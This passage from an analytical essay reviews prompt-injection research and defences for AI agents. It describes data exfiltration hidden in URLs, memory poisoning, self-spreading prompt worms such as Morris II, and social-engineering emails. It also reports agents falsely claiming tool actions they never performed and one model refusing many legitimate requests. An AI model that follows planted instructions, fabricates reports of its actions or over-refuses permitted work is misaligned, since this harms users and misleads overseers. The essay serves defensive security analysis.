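David C also fears that, as companies build language models into most of their applications, they will face a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and he writes that the flaw is "now rarely seen in websites".

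Vulnerability rankings do not support the claim that SQL injection has become rare, at least in software generally. In the same month, MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the CWE classification of software flaws, ranked it second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. The ranking is based on 39,080 vulnerability records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025).

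The ranking does not measure what share of websites have the flaw, so David C may be right that a typical site is much safer than it was in 2010, though he cites no figures. Known exploitation was also less common than the high rank might suggest. The catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used included four of the SQL injection flaws, compared with 20 of a related type that lets outsiders run operating system commands.

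SQL injection persists because a complete fix protects only the queries in which programmers use it. A programmer in a hurry can still paste a user's text into a command, and one such query may be enough for an attacker. David C's main argument still holds after this correction, because it requires only that a complete fix exists. His warning becomes more serious, because SQL injection still ranks second after nearly 30 years despite having a known fix. Organisations should not expect prompt injection, which has none, to fade as developers gain experience.

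### Whether predicting tokens rules out a boundary

The argument is weakest where it infers what a model can never do from how it works. "Predicting the next token" describes a model's output but does not limit what information the model can use, which can include labels showing where each passage came from. A model that never followed an instruction in a CV would still be predicting tokens. The way models work therefore explains why they have no guaranteed boundary, but it does not prove that they cannot learn a reliable one.

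David C mostly words his claim with this in mind, writing that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated. He goes further only when he discusses the confused deputy, where he argues that the risk "can't be mitigated".

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove the stronger claim. A model begins by converting each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. The word "approve" gets the same embedding in a system prompt as in a CV, so the model has to infer its source from the context. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in identifying the source is:

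error rate = ½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the model's internal representations of the two kinds of text differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are indistinguishable. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible classifier would get the source wrong 5% of the time.

The proof has two more premises. The first is that untrusted text must influence the model's output, since an assistant that ignored the CV could not score it. The second is that developers can train a model on only a finite number of examples, while an attacker can reword or encode a text in endless ways. The three researchers conclude that no safeguard within a model of this kind can guarantee that every attack is prevented.

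The paper calls perfect prevention "impossible", but its proof supports only the weaker claim that training on a finite set of examples cannot certify how a model will behave on all the others. It does not show that the model will fail on any of them. The researchers also assume that the representations still overlap after the model has taken context into account, and they support this with measurements on a single small model. When they tried five injection techniques on two small models, both models refused every time, although the length and tone of their answers changed.

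Their definition of security does not quite match prompt injection either. It requires that a model's decisions stay the same when someone rephrases or encodes the same content, but lets them depend on what untrusted text means. A model that approved every CV containing a request for approval, however the candidate phrased it, could satisfy the definition.

Experiments on existing models give David C firmer support. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models internally represent the source of a text. They placed identical passages from the web under different labels, such as "user" or "tool", and trained simple classifiers to detect the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels.

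The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels in place, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at an average of 85%. The average was still 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. Style affected the result more than the label did, and an attacker controls his writing style. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least confusion about the source and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

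These results show that labels do not create a dependable boundary in the models tested, but better training or a different design might.

### Attempts to build the boundary into the model

Several research groups think it could. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes three training-based methods. StruQ separates instructions and data into two channels and trains the model to follow only instructions in the instruction channel. Instruction Hierarchy trains a model to prioritise instructions from more privileged sources. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that carry out the authorised task over answers that follow an injected instruction. *LTBD* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains four markers that show where the trusted and untrusted text begin and end.

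Unlike the boundary in a parameterised query, a boundary that a model has learned may fail on inputs nobody has tried. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that when separation is only probabilistic, attackers can use automated search to find the cases where it fails. Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have since defeated both StruQ and SecAlign in tests.

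A more ambitious approach is to change the model's architecture. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token two possible embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. The data embedding is the instruction embedding rotated by 90 degrees. The software around the model chooses between them based on where the text came from, so a candidate cannot turn the CV into an instruction by imitating tags or style. Pant and colleagues cite this design as an early example of the separation that their proof does not rule out.

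Zverev and colleagues measured the effect by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scored well if it carried out the instruction only when it appeared in the instruction part. The change raised scores by 12 to 44 percentage points across six models. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of planted instructions and from 45% to 36% on another.

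In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer with the new embeddings. Yet attacks from the second set still succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 51% without the change. Losing track of where text came from cannot be the whole problem, because the information was available and the model often followed the planted instruction anyway. ASIDE only labels text as data, whereas a parameterised query also prevents the database from executing the surname.

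Supporters of architectural separation can fairly answer that this was an early test. The researchers left out training against attacks to isolate the effect of the embeddings, and combining the two might work much better. But the models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and each test was a single exchange in which the software already knew which text was data. Separation is harder for an agent that takes in emails, notes and search results over many steps. Until someone demonstrates a boundary that protects such an agent against attackers who know how the boundary works, an organisation has good reason to plan as David C advises, even though he has not proved that the risk is permanent.

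### Attacks that contain no instruction

Some researchers doubt that separating instructions from data would be enough even if it worked perfectly. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), it should prevent many attacks, but false data could still corrupt an agent's actions, for example by supplying the wrong value to a tool. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that several commercial agents were vulnerable to such attacks, in which an outsider's data was disguised as trusted data.

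Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether the statement is true. If the assistant disregards all such statements, it will reject genuine approvals, and if it accepts them all, it will pay out on forged ones.

They turn this into a simple proof. Suppose an assistant cannot tell a genuine approval from a forged one, because both emails look the same and it has no way to check. It must then be equally likely to pay in both cases. If it pays 90% of the time, 90% of forgeries succeed and 10% of honest claims fail. Paying less often stops more forgeries but also rejects more honest claims.

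*On Task, Off Track* (2026) partly avoids the problem by allowing outside content to inform a task, and even guide how the assistant carries it out, but not to authorise a departure from what the user asked. Under this rule a CV can describe the candidate's experience but cannot change the criteria for scoring it. The refund is more difficult, because the user may have asked the assistant to pay any claim that the head of department has approved. The request in the email would then fall within the task even though the approval is false.

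The proof applies only where the assistant cannot check the claim, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not show how often this happens. A company could have the payment software look for the approval in its own records, or ask the head of department, before releasing any money.

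## The view that the assistant is like an employee who can be deceived

In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (11 March 2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu argue that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people through false identities, misplaced trust or pressure. A forged refund approval, for example, could fool a new employee or an AI assistant. Companies have long limited the damage by restricting how much any one employee can pay out, and Shadwell and Spânu want organisations to treat AI agents in the same way.

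Early attackers could put a command to AI agents on a Wikipedia page. Newer models follow such commands less often, according to Shadwell and Spânu, and attackers have responded by adding pretexts that might also work on a person. Filtering the input is therefore not enough. Designers should assume that some deceptions will succeed and limit the harm these can cause. They should ask which controls would be needed for a human in a similar job, and build those.

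OpenAI had already made the comparison in December 2025, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a post about its web browser with a built-in agent. The company wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it expected constant testing and retraining to reduce the risk.

### A worker who can give refunds

Shadwell and Spânu imagine a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards when an order arrives late or damaged. The company has to trust the worker to pay for the right reasons, but customers may falsely claim that a refund never arrived, or threaten harm. The company gives the worker rules but expects some customers to get around them, so its software limits how much each customer can receive and flags possible phishing emails.

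The limit works equally well when the worker is an AI agent. If the payment software allows refunds of up to €50 per customer, a customer who convinces the agent to refund €500 will still receive no more than €50, because the software checks only the amount. This is a deterministic control, a safeguard that ordinary code enforces regardless of the model's output.

### An email written as office routine

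As evidence that attacks have changed, the post reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring and listed ordinary tasks. It also claimed that the recipient's assistant had permission to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on the company's process for new employees.

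OpenAI does not give the number of trials, and the figure applies to a single user request. That request helped the attacker because it was broad and about the same subject as the email.

The email closely matches ShadowLeak, the attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Radware, the security firm that discovered the flaw, reports in *ShadowLeak* (2025) that a simple version worked roughly half the time. It worked considerably more often when the researchers added urgency and made the destination look like a compliance service. A plausible pretext therefore helped, but the attack differed from ordinary phishing because the pretext only had to work on the assistant. Radware describes instructions in tiny or white text that the employee would not notice.

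*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested persuasion alone, excluding fake system messages and open commands to override instructions. Six email agents identified every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none. The researchers then had one language model write new phishing emails while a second repeatedly revised the first model's instructions, keeping a revision only if the target agent did worse. Four of the six agents were much more vulnerable to the new emails, while the performance of those based on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash remained comparatively stable.

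Requests that appeared to continue existing work were more likely to deceive the agents, while appeals to authority or urgency tended to make attacks easier to detect. In one example, the sender mentioned a recent meeting, approved a plan for moving data and asked a colleague to reply with an access token. When the researchers replaced this kind of framing with authority and urgency, the agents based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash identified every email as an attack.

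These are small tests with weak correlations, and the analysis of persuasion covers only 21 cases of compliance. The agents also chose actions and drafted replies without sending anything. Still, the results support OpenAI's observation that a dull, well-informed message can succeed where an obvious scam fails. Radware's result for urgency conflicts with this, but it came from an earlier system and an attack that included hidden commands.

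### Whether detecting an attack is like detecting a lie

Some suppliers offer "AI firewalls", which classify incoming text as malicious or harmless before an agent processes it. Shadwell and Spânu write that these products do not usually catch fully developed attacks. The classifier faces "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", often without the context it needs. For instance, a classifier could not tell a forged approval, like the one in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example, from a genuine one by its text.

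The claim is less convincing for attacks that contain commands, including the one OpenAI reproduces. A classifier can flag an outside email as suspicious because it authorises an assistant to submit personal data to an unfamiliar address, whether or not the restructuring is real. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that a dedicated detector flagged every reworded injection in its tests, with no false alarms, though attackers who can study a detector may be better at evading it.

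### Sources, sinks and the Safe Url check

OpenAI combines the comparison with an older method from security engineering called source-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both. Applied to the refund example and three attacks described earlier, the method gives these pairs:

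| Case | Source | Sink |
|---|---|---|
| Refund example | A customer's message | Issuing a refund |
| bunq test | The description of a €0.02 payment | Showing a message in the bank's own app |
| EchoLeak | An email from outside | Loading an image from an address the model wrote |
| ShadowLeak | An email from outside | Opening a web address from OpenAI's servers |

An organisation often cannot remove the source, because the assistant's job is to process messages from outside. It can instead control the sink, as the payment software does with refunds. But a leak of private data has no amount to cap, so OpenAI built a different control, Safe Url. It is meant to detect when information the assistant learned in a conversation is about to reach a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way.

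EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both hid stolen data in a web address. OpenAI gives a harmless example of this method, a car search link that also reveals that the user lives in London.

According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the check relies on an index of public web addresses, which a program compiles much as a search engine would, without access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically. An address that a model has just put together from someone's private data is very unlikely to be there, so the software treats it as unverified without having to recognise the secret or the deception.

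OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. EchoLeak had exploited a similar weakness in Teams.

The researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023. The blog's post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the new check a significant improvement but warns that small amounts of data can still get out. An earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps, so the protection also depends on OpenAI's developers applying it everywhere. The check does not stop a model from following planted instructions.

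OpenAI writes that in most cases it knows of, the model's training makes it refuse, so Safe Url is not needed, but the company publishes no figures. *The Framing Gap* found no leaks in 48 valid trials of the ChatGPT product, while the model behind it leaked up to 100% of the time when the researchers used it directly. The researchers could not see inside the product and do not attribute the difference to any particular safeguard.

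### Limits for one worker and for many copies

The comparison with employees works best for limits on authority, but a limit that suits a person may be too loose for a model.

He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, gave 11 models control of simulated payment, shopping and messaging apps. Another model played a fraudster who could contact the agent only through messages. In one recurring failure, the fraudster first requested a trivial sum, such as ¥50, and ended by requesting more than ¥3,000. The agents judged each request separately and overlooked the growing total. A limit on the total for each customer would have addressed this, but a limit on single payments would not.

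Copies of a model are also more alike than colleagues are. A fraudster who deceives one of 200 support workers has to start again with the next, who may be more experienced or in a worse mood. 200 copies of a model share the same weaknesses, and some tricks also work on other models. If a false story reliably obtains the €50 maximum, using it from 10,000 customer accounts would cost the company €500,000 without any refund exceeding the limit. The company therefore also needs a limit on total refunds across all copies, or an alarm for when refunds rise unusually fast.

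### Suspicion and memory

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan ask why a fast-food worker would refuse to give a customer the contents of the cash drawer. They describe three layers of defence. People have instincts about risk, especially when an action is hard to reverse. They also learn whom to trust from repeated dealings and remember who has cheated them. Employers add training, approval procedures and a manager to consult.

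People also stop and reconsider when something feels wrong, which Schneier and Raghavan call an "interruption reflex". An unsure worker can ask the boss, but a model tends to make the decision itself because its developers trained it to give answers and to please.

The essay calls current models "far more gullible than people" but supports this with anecdotes rather than a comparison. It also concedes that people can be deceived. A man who telephoned fast-food restaurants and claimed to be a police officer persuaded managers to strip-search their employees.

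Two experiments compared how people and agents respond to dark patterns, which are website designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), the designs misled 200 human participants in 31% to 33% of tasks and agents in more than 70%. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided the designs 67.5% of the time, and the best agent avoided them 68.3% of the time. These results conflict, so it is hard to defend a general claim about whether people or agents are more gullible. Neither experiment involved a fraudster who could adapt a story to the victim.

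There is better evidence that agents lack the interruption reflex. In tests by He and colleagues, agents checked on average about 14.5% of the suspicious points they could have verified, and the most careful model checked 31.6%. Attacks succeeded much more often at the difficulty level where checking was impossible. They attribute this to the agents being unable to check, but the fraudster also knew more about the victim at that level. At the hardest level, accomplices answered the agent's enquiries by confirming the false story, and the agent proceeded with more confidence than before.

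Employees and assistants are more closely matched in how they learn from past attacks. An employee who gets a strange call on Monday will be warier on Tuesday. A model does not learn from Monday's conversation unless the software saves notes, which attackers can corrupt, or the supplier retrains it. But retraining can update every copy at once. OpenAI built an automated attacker that found an email that could make Atlas's agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. The company trained a new model against this type of attack and released it to all Atlas users. The organisation using the assistant still has to wait for the supplier to discover the attack.

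### Accountability

An employer can question a deceived employee, who may remember what seemed odd and has a job to lose. A model has no job to lose, and its account of its own actions may be false. A study by He and colleagues counted how often agents claimed to have done something, such as calling the police, without using the tool needed to do it. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in 160 Chinese-language tasks, and GPT-6 made 54.

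Safety instructions can lead an assistant to make more false claims. When the researchers added such instructions to GLM-5, the attack success rate fell from 61.8% to 36.9%, but false claims rose from 187 to 221. An investigator should therefore rely on records that ordinary software makes of each tool call. Radware recommends logging who requested each action, what the assistant did and why, and controlling the assistant as strictly as a person with equivalent access.

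### Whether the comparison misleads

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected to comparing prompt injection with scams after OpenAI's December statement. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how models process text. The news site also argued that people can learn to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can fix its models. Treating the two as equivalent shifts responsibility onto users, or suggests that an agent's failures are acceptable because people fail too.

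*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) is closer to OpenAI's position and argues that web agents inherit the blind spots fraudsters exploit in people. But the SEA results support The Decoder on the technical point. He and colleagues repeated their attacks with an added command to disregard the safety rules. Such a command would normally make a person more suspicious. Claude Opus 4.6 reacted similarly, and the attack success rate fell from 35.0% to 15.6%. For GPT-6 it rose from 16.9% to 42.5%. Attacks on GPT-5.4 with safety instructions succeeded in 0.6% of the tasks without the command and 45.0% with it.

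The researchers conclude that resisting deception and resisting injection are separate abilities. OpenAI's current definition of prompt injection as "a type of social engineering attack" is therefore too broad, and organisations should test their assistants for both abilities.

The charge about responsibility is only partly fair. In its December post, OpenAI does ask users to review confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. A confirmation request also gives the attacker a person to deceive, and OpenAI warns in its post on links that frequent warnings can teach people to click through them. But in the refund example, most people would blame the company for letting a new clerk pay out unlimited sums, and the same reasoning applies to whoever decides what an assistant can do.

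The comparison also assumes that the worker knows who the employer is. A customer-service worker may believe a customer's lie but will rarely mistake the customer for the boss, whereas an AI assistant may do either. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), says these systems need much clearer boundaries on whose instructions they should follow. Limits on refunds help with both mistakes, but teaching a model to doubt customers' stories helps only with lies.

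### Whether a better model could outdo a person

Shadwell and Spânu expect a "maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a human worker, but add that using one is not always feasible or worth the cost.

He and colleagues' results offer some support. When no prompt injection was added, fraudsters succeeded against GPT-6 in 16.9% of the Chinese tasks, compared with 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. But the study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether GPT-6 did better than a person would. *DECEPTICON* found the opposite trend for manipulative web design, which worked better on larger models and on those that reasoned more.

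Some of the apparent resistance is also just a tendency to refuse requests. The fraudsters' success rate against GPT-5.4 was 18.1%, almost as low as against GPT-6. But GPT-5.4 also refused 45% of legitimate requests in a companion test, which would be unacceptable in a customer-service worker. In English, the fraudsters' success rate against GPT-5.4 rose to 43.1%. He and colleagues did not test GPT-6 in English.

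A company that processes thousands of routine messages may prefer a small model because it is cheaper. After Qwen3-8B, a small model, was trained on simulated frauds, fraudsters still obtained money or sensitive information in 38.8% of tasks, down from 84.3%. The trained model refused only 5% of legitimate requests.

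## The view that injected prompts are a form of malware

Comparing an assistant to a deceived employee helps explain how an attacker gets it to do one harmful thing. The comparison is less useful for attacks that continue afterwards, for example because the planted text stays in the assistant's memory or the assistant passes it on to other people's assistants. Computer viruses and worms have persisted and spread in similar ways for decades.

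Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that injected prompts have become a new class of malware, which they call promptware. They define it as any text, image or sound given to an application built on a language model in order to exploit the application's permissions for a malicious purpose. In their view, prompt injection is only how the attacker gets in, and the steps that follow increasingly resemble a malware campaign.

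The definition does not require an attack to last or spread, so a single hidden sentence in a CV could count as malware. Whether to call it that is partly a matter of taste, but the claim that attacks now pass through several stages is easier to test.

### The seven stages

A kill chain is a list of the stages an attack goes through to reach its goal. The defence company Lockheed Martin published a well-known one for computer attacks in 2011. Defenders use kill chains because blocking any one stage stops an attack that needs them all. Nassi and colleagues published a five-stage version for language models on 14 January 2026. A revision of 10 February, by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), has seven stages.

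Initial access is the prompt injection itself. It corresponds to the infected attachment or software flaw that lets malware onto a computer, but the researchers, like David C, think no update can remove current language models' vulnerability to prompt injection.

Privilege escalation normally means that an intruder moves from an ordinary user's account to an administrator's and can open more files. Here it means a jailbreak, which leaves the assistant's permissions unchanged but gets the model to use them in ways it would otherwise refuse. An assistant that can already search the whole mailbox can leak it without administrator rights. A jailbreak may not be necessary either, since the researchers accept that initial access is enough when the attacker wants something the model would do anyway.

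Attackers usually carry out reconnaissance, or find out what there is to attack, before they break in. In promptware, this stage comes after the jailbreak, when the injected text makes the model reveal which services and tools it can reach, so the attacker does not have to know the victim's set-up in advance. Only one of the paper's 36 cases includes this stage, perhaps because anyone can open an account with a commercial assistant and study it before attacking.

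Ordinary malware persists by surviving a restart, for instance by scheduling itself to run again, while promptware persists in the text an assistant draws on. In the weaker form of persistence, a poisoned email or document stays in place and works only when the assistant retrieves it for a later question, which becomes less likely as newer items accumulate. The two-cent transfer at bunq also counts as persistent in this sense, because its description remained in the customer's payment history.

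In the stronger form, the attacker's text gets into the assistant's memory, which the software adds to every conversation. Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, demonstrated this on ChatGPT in 2024. A user asked for a summary of a shared document, and instructions in the document made ChatGPT save the attacker's text as a memory. That memory then influenced every later conversation. Replacing the user's laptop would not have removed the memory, because it belonged to the ChatGPT account.

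Command and control is the stage at which ordinary malware contacts the attacker's server for new instructions. An assistant can do something similar if a saved instruction makes it visit a web page and follow the text there, which the attacker can change at any time. This happened in two of the 36 cases. In October 2024, Rehberger made ChatGPT fetch instructions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The other case was Reprompt, the attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which lasted only one session. Unlike malware on a computer, which can contact its server at any hour, ChatGPT in Rehberger's attack fetched instructions only when the user was talking to it.

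Lateral movement in a company network means getting from one computer to the next, often with a stolen password. The researchers apply the term more widely. When a calendar invitation made Google's assistant open Zoom and stream video of the user, they counted the step from calendar to Zoom as lateral movement. But the assistant was using a permission it already had, and the attacker did not gain a second machine. An assistant that copies the attacker's text into messages to other people is much closer to lateral movement in the network sense.

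Actions on the objective are the harm the attacker wanted. Ordinary malware may steal files or encrypt them for ransom, while promptware most often steals data. The match is close, but a promptware attacker is limited to what the assistant can do. In 2023 a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a vehicle for one dollar, but the dealer lost nothing. In early 2025 AiXBT, an agent that traded cryptocurrency, sent an attacker about $105,000, but the attacker had first gained access to its control panel, so the case is closer to an ordinary break-in than to an injected document.

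### How a prompt can copy itself

The word "malware" fits best when the injected text copies itself. In 2024 Nassi and two other researchers presented Morris II, a worm that spreads through email assistants. An attacker sends a user an email containing instructions, and the user's mail system stores it. When the user later asks the assistant to draft a message, the software retrieves old emails as background, including the attacker's. The model follows the instructions and copies them into the draft, along with private information. When the user sends the draft, the instructions enter the next person's mailbox.

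The Morris II worm depends on people continuing to write and send email, whereas the NotPetya malware spread through company networks without anyone having to send it on. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an essay by the four researchers in Schneier on Security, compares promptware campaigns with NotPetya and Stuxnet, another piece of malware, but describes the spread of Morris II as "sublinear", meaning slower than proportional growth.

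Later experiments have tried to remove the dependence on people. AgentHopper, which Rehberger presented in December 2025, spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. *AgentWorm* (2026) criticises Morris II for being tested in a "toy sandbox" and for ceasing to spread once the assistant no longer retrieves the poisoned email. It reports an attack that passed from agent to agent on OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) claims that its worm crossed between different frameworks without human action. The worm's text survives in files that the agents reload on a schedule, so nobody has to ask a question that retrieves it. If these results hold outside the researchers' tests, organisations could no longer rely on their employees' pace of work to slow a worm.

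### Counting the stages in 36 cases

The revised paper sorts 36 published studies and incidents by the stages they reached.

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Persistence | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 18 | 11 |

Of the 22 longer attacks, 13 reached four stages, nine reached five, and none reached six or seven. The paper also gives the total as at least 21 in its abstract and at least 15 in its introduction. The lower figure matches the number of cases from 2025 and 2026 alone.

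The four-stage threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because entry, a jailbreak and a harmful result already count as three stages. In five of the 13 four-stage attacks, the fourth stage was only the poisoned item remaining in the mail or document store. Excluding those five reduces the total from 22 to 17.

The counts also depend on judgement. In January, Nassi and colleagues listed a demonstration against Claude Computer Use, which lets a model operate a computer, as having all five stages of their chain. In February they described it as a four-stage attack, even though they had expanded the chain to seven stages. They also wrote in January that several attacks had followed the complete chain, but none followed all seven stages of the later version.

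### A trend in attacks or a trend in research

The researchers conclude that attacks have progressed from two or three stages to "routinely" reaching four or more. The share with at least four stages was zero in 2023, 58% in 2024 and 71% after that. The 2023 figure is a weak baseline because it covers only three cases. The rise after 2024 is also uncertain, because counting one more stage in each of two shorter 2024 attacks could have raised that year's share to 75%.

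A larger problem is that the researchers do not state how they chose the cases. Academics, security firms, bloggers and one newspaper produced 35 of the 36, many by testing commercial products. The exception is Freysa, a chatbot that released about $47,000 in cryptocurrency on the 482nd attempt in a public contest. Rehberger alone supplied 12 cases, and three of the nine five-stage attacks come from Nassi's own studies.

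Researchers have a reason to build longer attacks, because conferences are more likely to accept demonstrations that go beyond earlier ones. A criminal whose two-stage attack works has no such reason. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of a trend in research than in crime, and it doesn't show how often criminals use these methods.

Still, part of the change is real. Attackers could not poison an assistant's memory before assistants had memory, or make a chatbot open Zoom before it had tools. As suppliers added these features, researchers found ways to misuse them. An organisation can use the 36 cases to learn what could happen to an assistant with similar features, but not to estimate how likely that is.

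### Breaking the chain after entry

Like David C and OpenAI, the researchers advise defenders to plan for attacks that get in. Their kill chain adds a list of later points at which defenders can stop an attack. One of their examples, AgentFlayer, shows how many such points there can be. An outsider files a support ticket, and the company's software copies it into the developers' task list. When a developer later asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to summarise the open tickets, the model searches for passwords and similar credentials, which the ticket refers to by a harmless name, and sends them to the attacker.

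The company could keep outside tickets away from the editor, store credentials where the editor cannot reach them, turn off the setting that lets the editor run tools without approval, or block connections to unfamiliar sites. None of these measures depends on the model detecting that the ticket is an attack.

Several imperfect safeguards can together stop most attacks if they fail independently. For example, if an attack has to pass four such safeguards and each stops half the attempts that reach it, only one attempt in 16 succeeds. In an assistant, however, the same model often decides whether to follow injected text, save it to memory and call a tool, so wording that deceives it once may deceive it again. A limit in ordinary code or an informed person's approval adds more protection than asking the same model a second time.

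Fourteen of the 36 attacks did their harm in only two or three stages, which left defenders few later stages to block. EchoLeak needed neither the assistant's memory nor a second victim. After getting in, the only stage an attacker still needs is the harmful action, so limits on the assistant's actions are the priority. Controls on memory and spread mainly reduce how long an attack lasts and how many people it reaches.

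Those controls deserve more attention than they have received. Most research has focused on entry and jailbreaks, and the paper's review of safeguards found three kinds against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. The researchers ran no experiments, so all of these ratings are their own assessments.

Of the later stages, memory has the best test evidence. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 12 models, using working tools in isolated systems. Indirect prompt injection led to unsafe outcomes in an average of 9% of tasks, compared with 42% when the harmful instructions were already in the agent's memory. In the memory tests, a stored rule linked a harmless-sounding phrase to a harmful action, and an ordinary request from the user contained the phrase. The rate of unsafe outcomes in these tests ranged from 3.8%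 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.3% for GLM-4.7-Flash.

The tests began with the memory already poisoned, so they do not measure how often an outsider could get text into it. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged all the results, including its own. Even so, the gap between 9% and 42% suggests that most of these models are much more likely to act on text in their own notes than on text in a stranger's email. This supports requiring a person's approval before an assistant saves anything to memory, one of the safeguards that Nassi and colleagues list.

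Li and colleagues also tested attacks spread over several sessions, in which an early step planted something that a later request triggered. These attacks caused unsafe outcomes in 51% of tasks on average. The attacker in those tests talked to the agent directly, so the figure applies to a hostile user rather than to someone who can only send an email.

### What malware scanners can catch

Antivirus software identifies malware by its code or behaviour, whereas an injected prompt may be only a few sentences in an email. Nassi and colleagues argue that the filters suppliers place around models have the same weakness as scanners that recognise only known malware, because they can miss new wording.

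Conventional security tools become useful again when an injected prompt leads an agent to run ordinary malware, because endpoint protection can look for that program as it would for any other. This happened in two of Rehberger's demonstrations, one against Claude Computer Use and one against Devin, an AI programming agent. In both, the malware stayed on the machine and kept in contact with the attacker without relying further on the model.

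Skills, add-on packages that give an agent new abilities, are a similar case. Li and colleagues tested agents with real malicious skills that combined useful functions with hidden harmful ones. When they moved the harmful part from the readable description into the skill's scripts, unsafe outcomes averaged 62%, the worst result in the study. The agents often failed to notice the problem, but because scripts are code, a company can scan them before anyone installs the skill.

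Other tools do not need to recognise malicious language. One defence against worms like Morris II compares what an assistant receives with what it sends, looking for signs that the text is copying itself. It can act only after the first infection, and its developers would have to update it as attackers learned to vary the copies. Another tool, the canary token, is a unique marker that a company places in sensitive data so that software can raise an alarm if the marker appears where it should not. This check can miss a leak if a model summarises the data and leaves the marker out.

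Security add-ons that watch an agent's actions have so far produced modest gains. Li and colleagues tried three of them on five models. Two mostly raised the overall score, which combines safety, recognition of attacks and completed work, by about 2 to 8 points out of 100, and the third made almost no difference. In one set of injection tests on GLM-5, an add-on called Shield reduced unsafe outcomes from 9.4% to 5.0%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 96.1% to 85.1%. That is about four fewer unsafe outcomes and 11 fewer completed tasks per 100, in tests where every task contained an attack. If Shield interfered as much with ordinary work, where attacks are rarer, users would lose many more completed tasks for each unsafe outcome avoided.

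## Whether models and filters can stop injected instructions

An organisation would have much less to worry about if suppliers could stop a model from following injected instructions. Suppliers try to do this by marking outside text as data, training the model to give that text less authority than the user's request, and screening the text with a separate classifier before the model receives it.

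### Marking, training and screening

Marking changes how outside text appears to the model, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three versions, which put markers around the text, insert a mark throughout it or encode all of it. Microsoft uses the method, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

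Google tested marking on Gemini by inserting a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction. The model apparently became less likely to recognise the instruction at all, rather than more likely to recognise that a stranger had written it.

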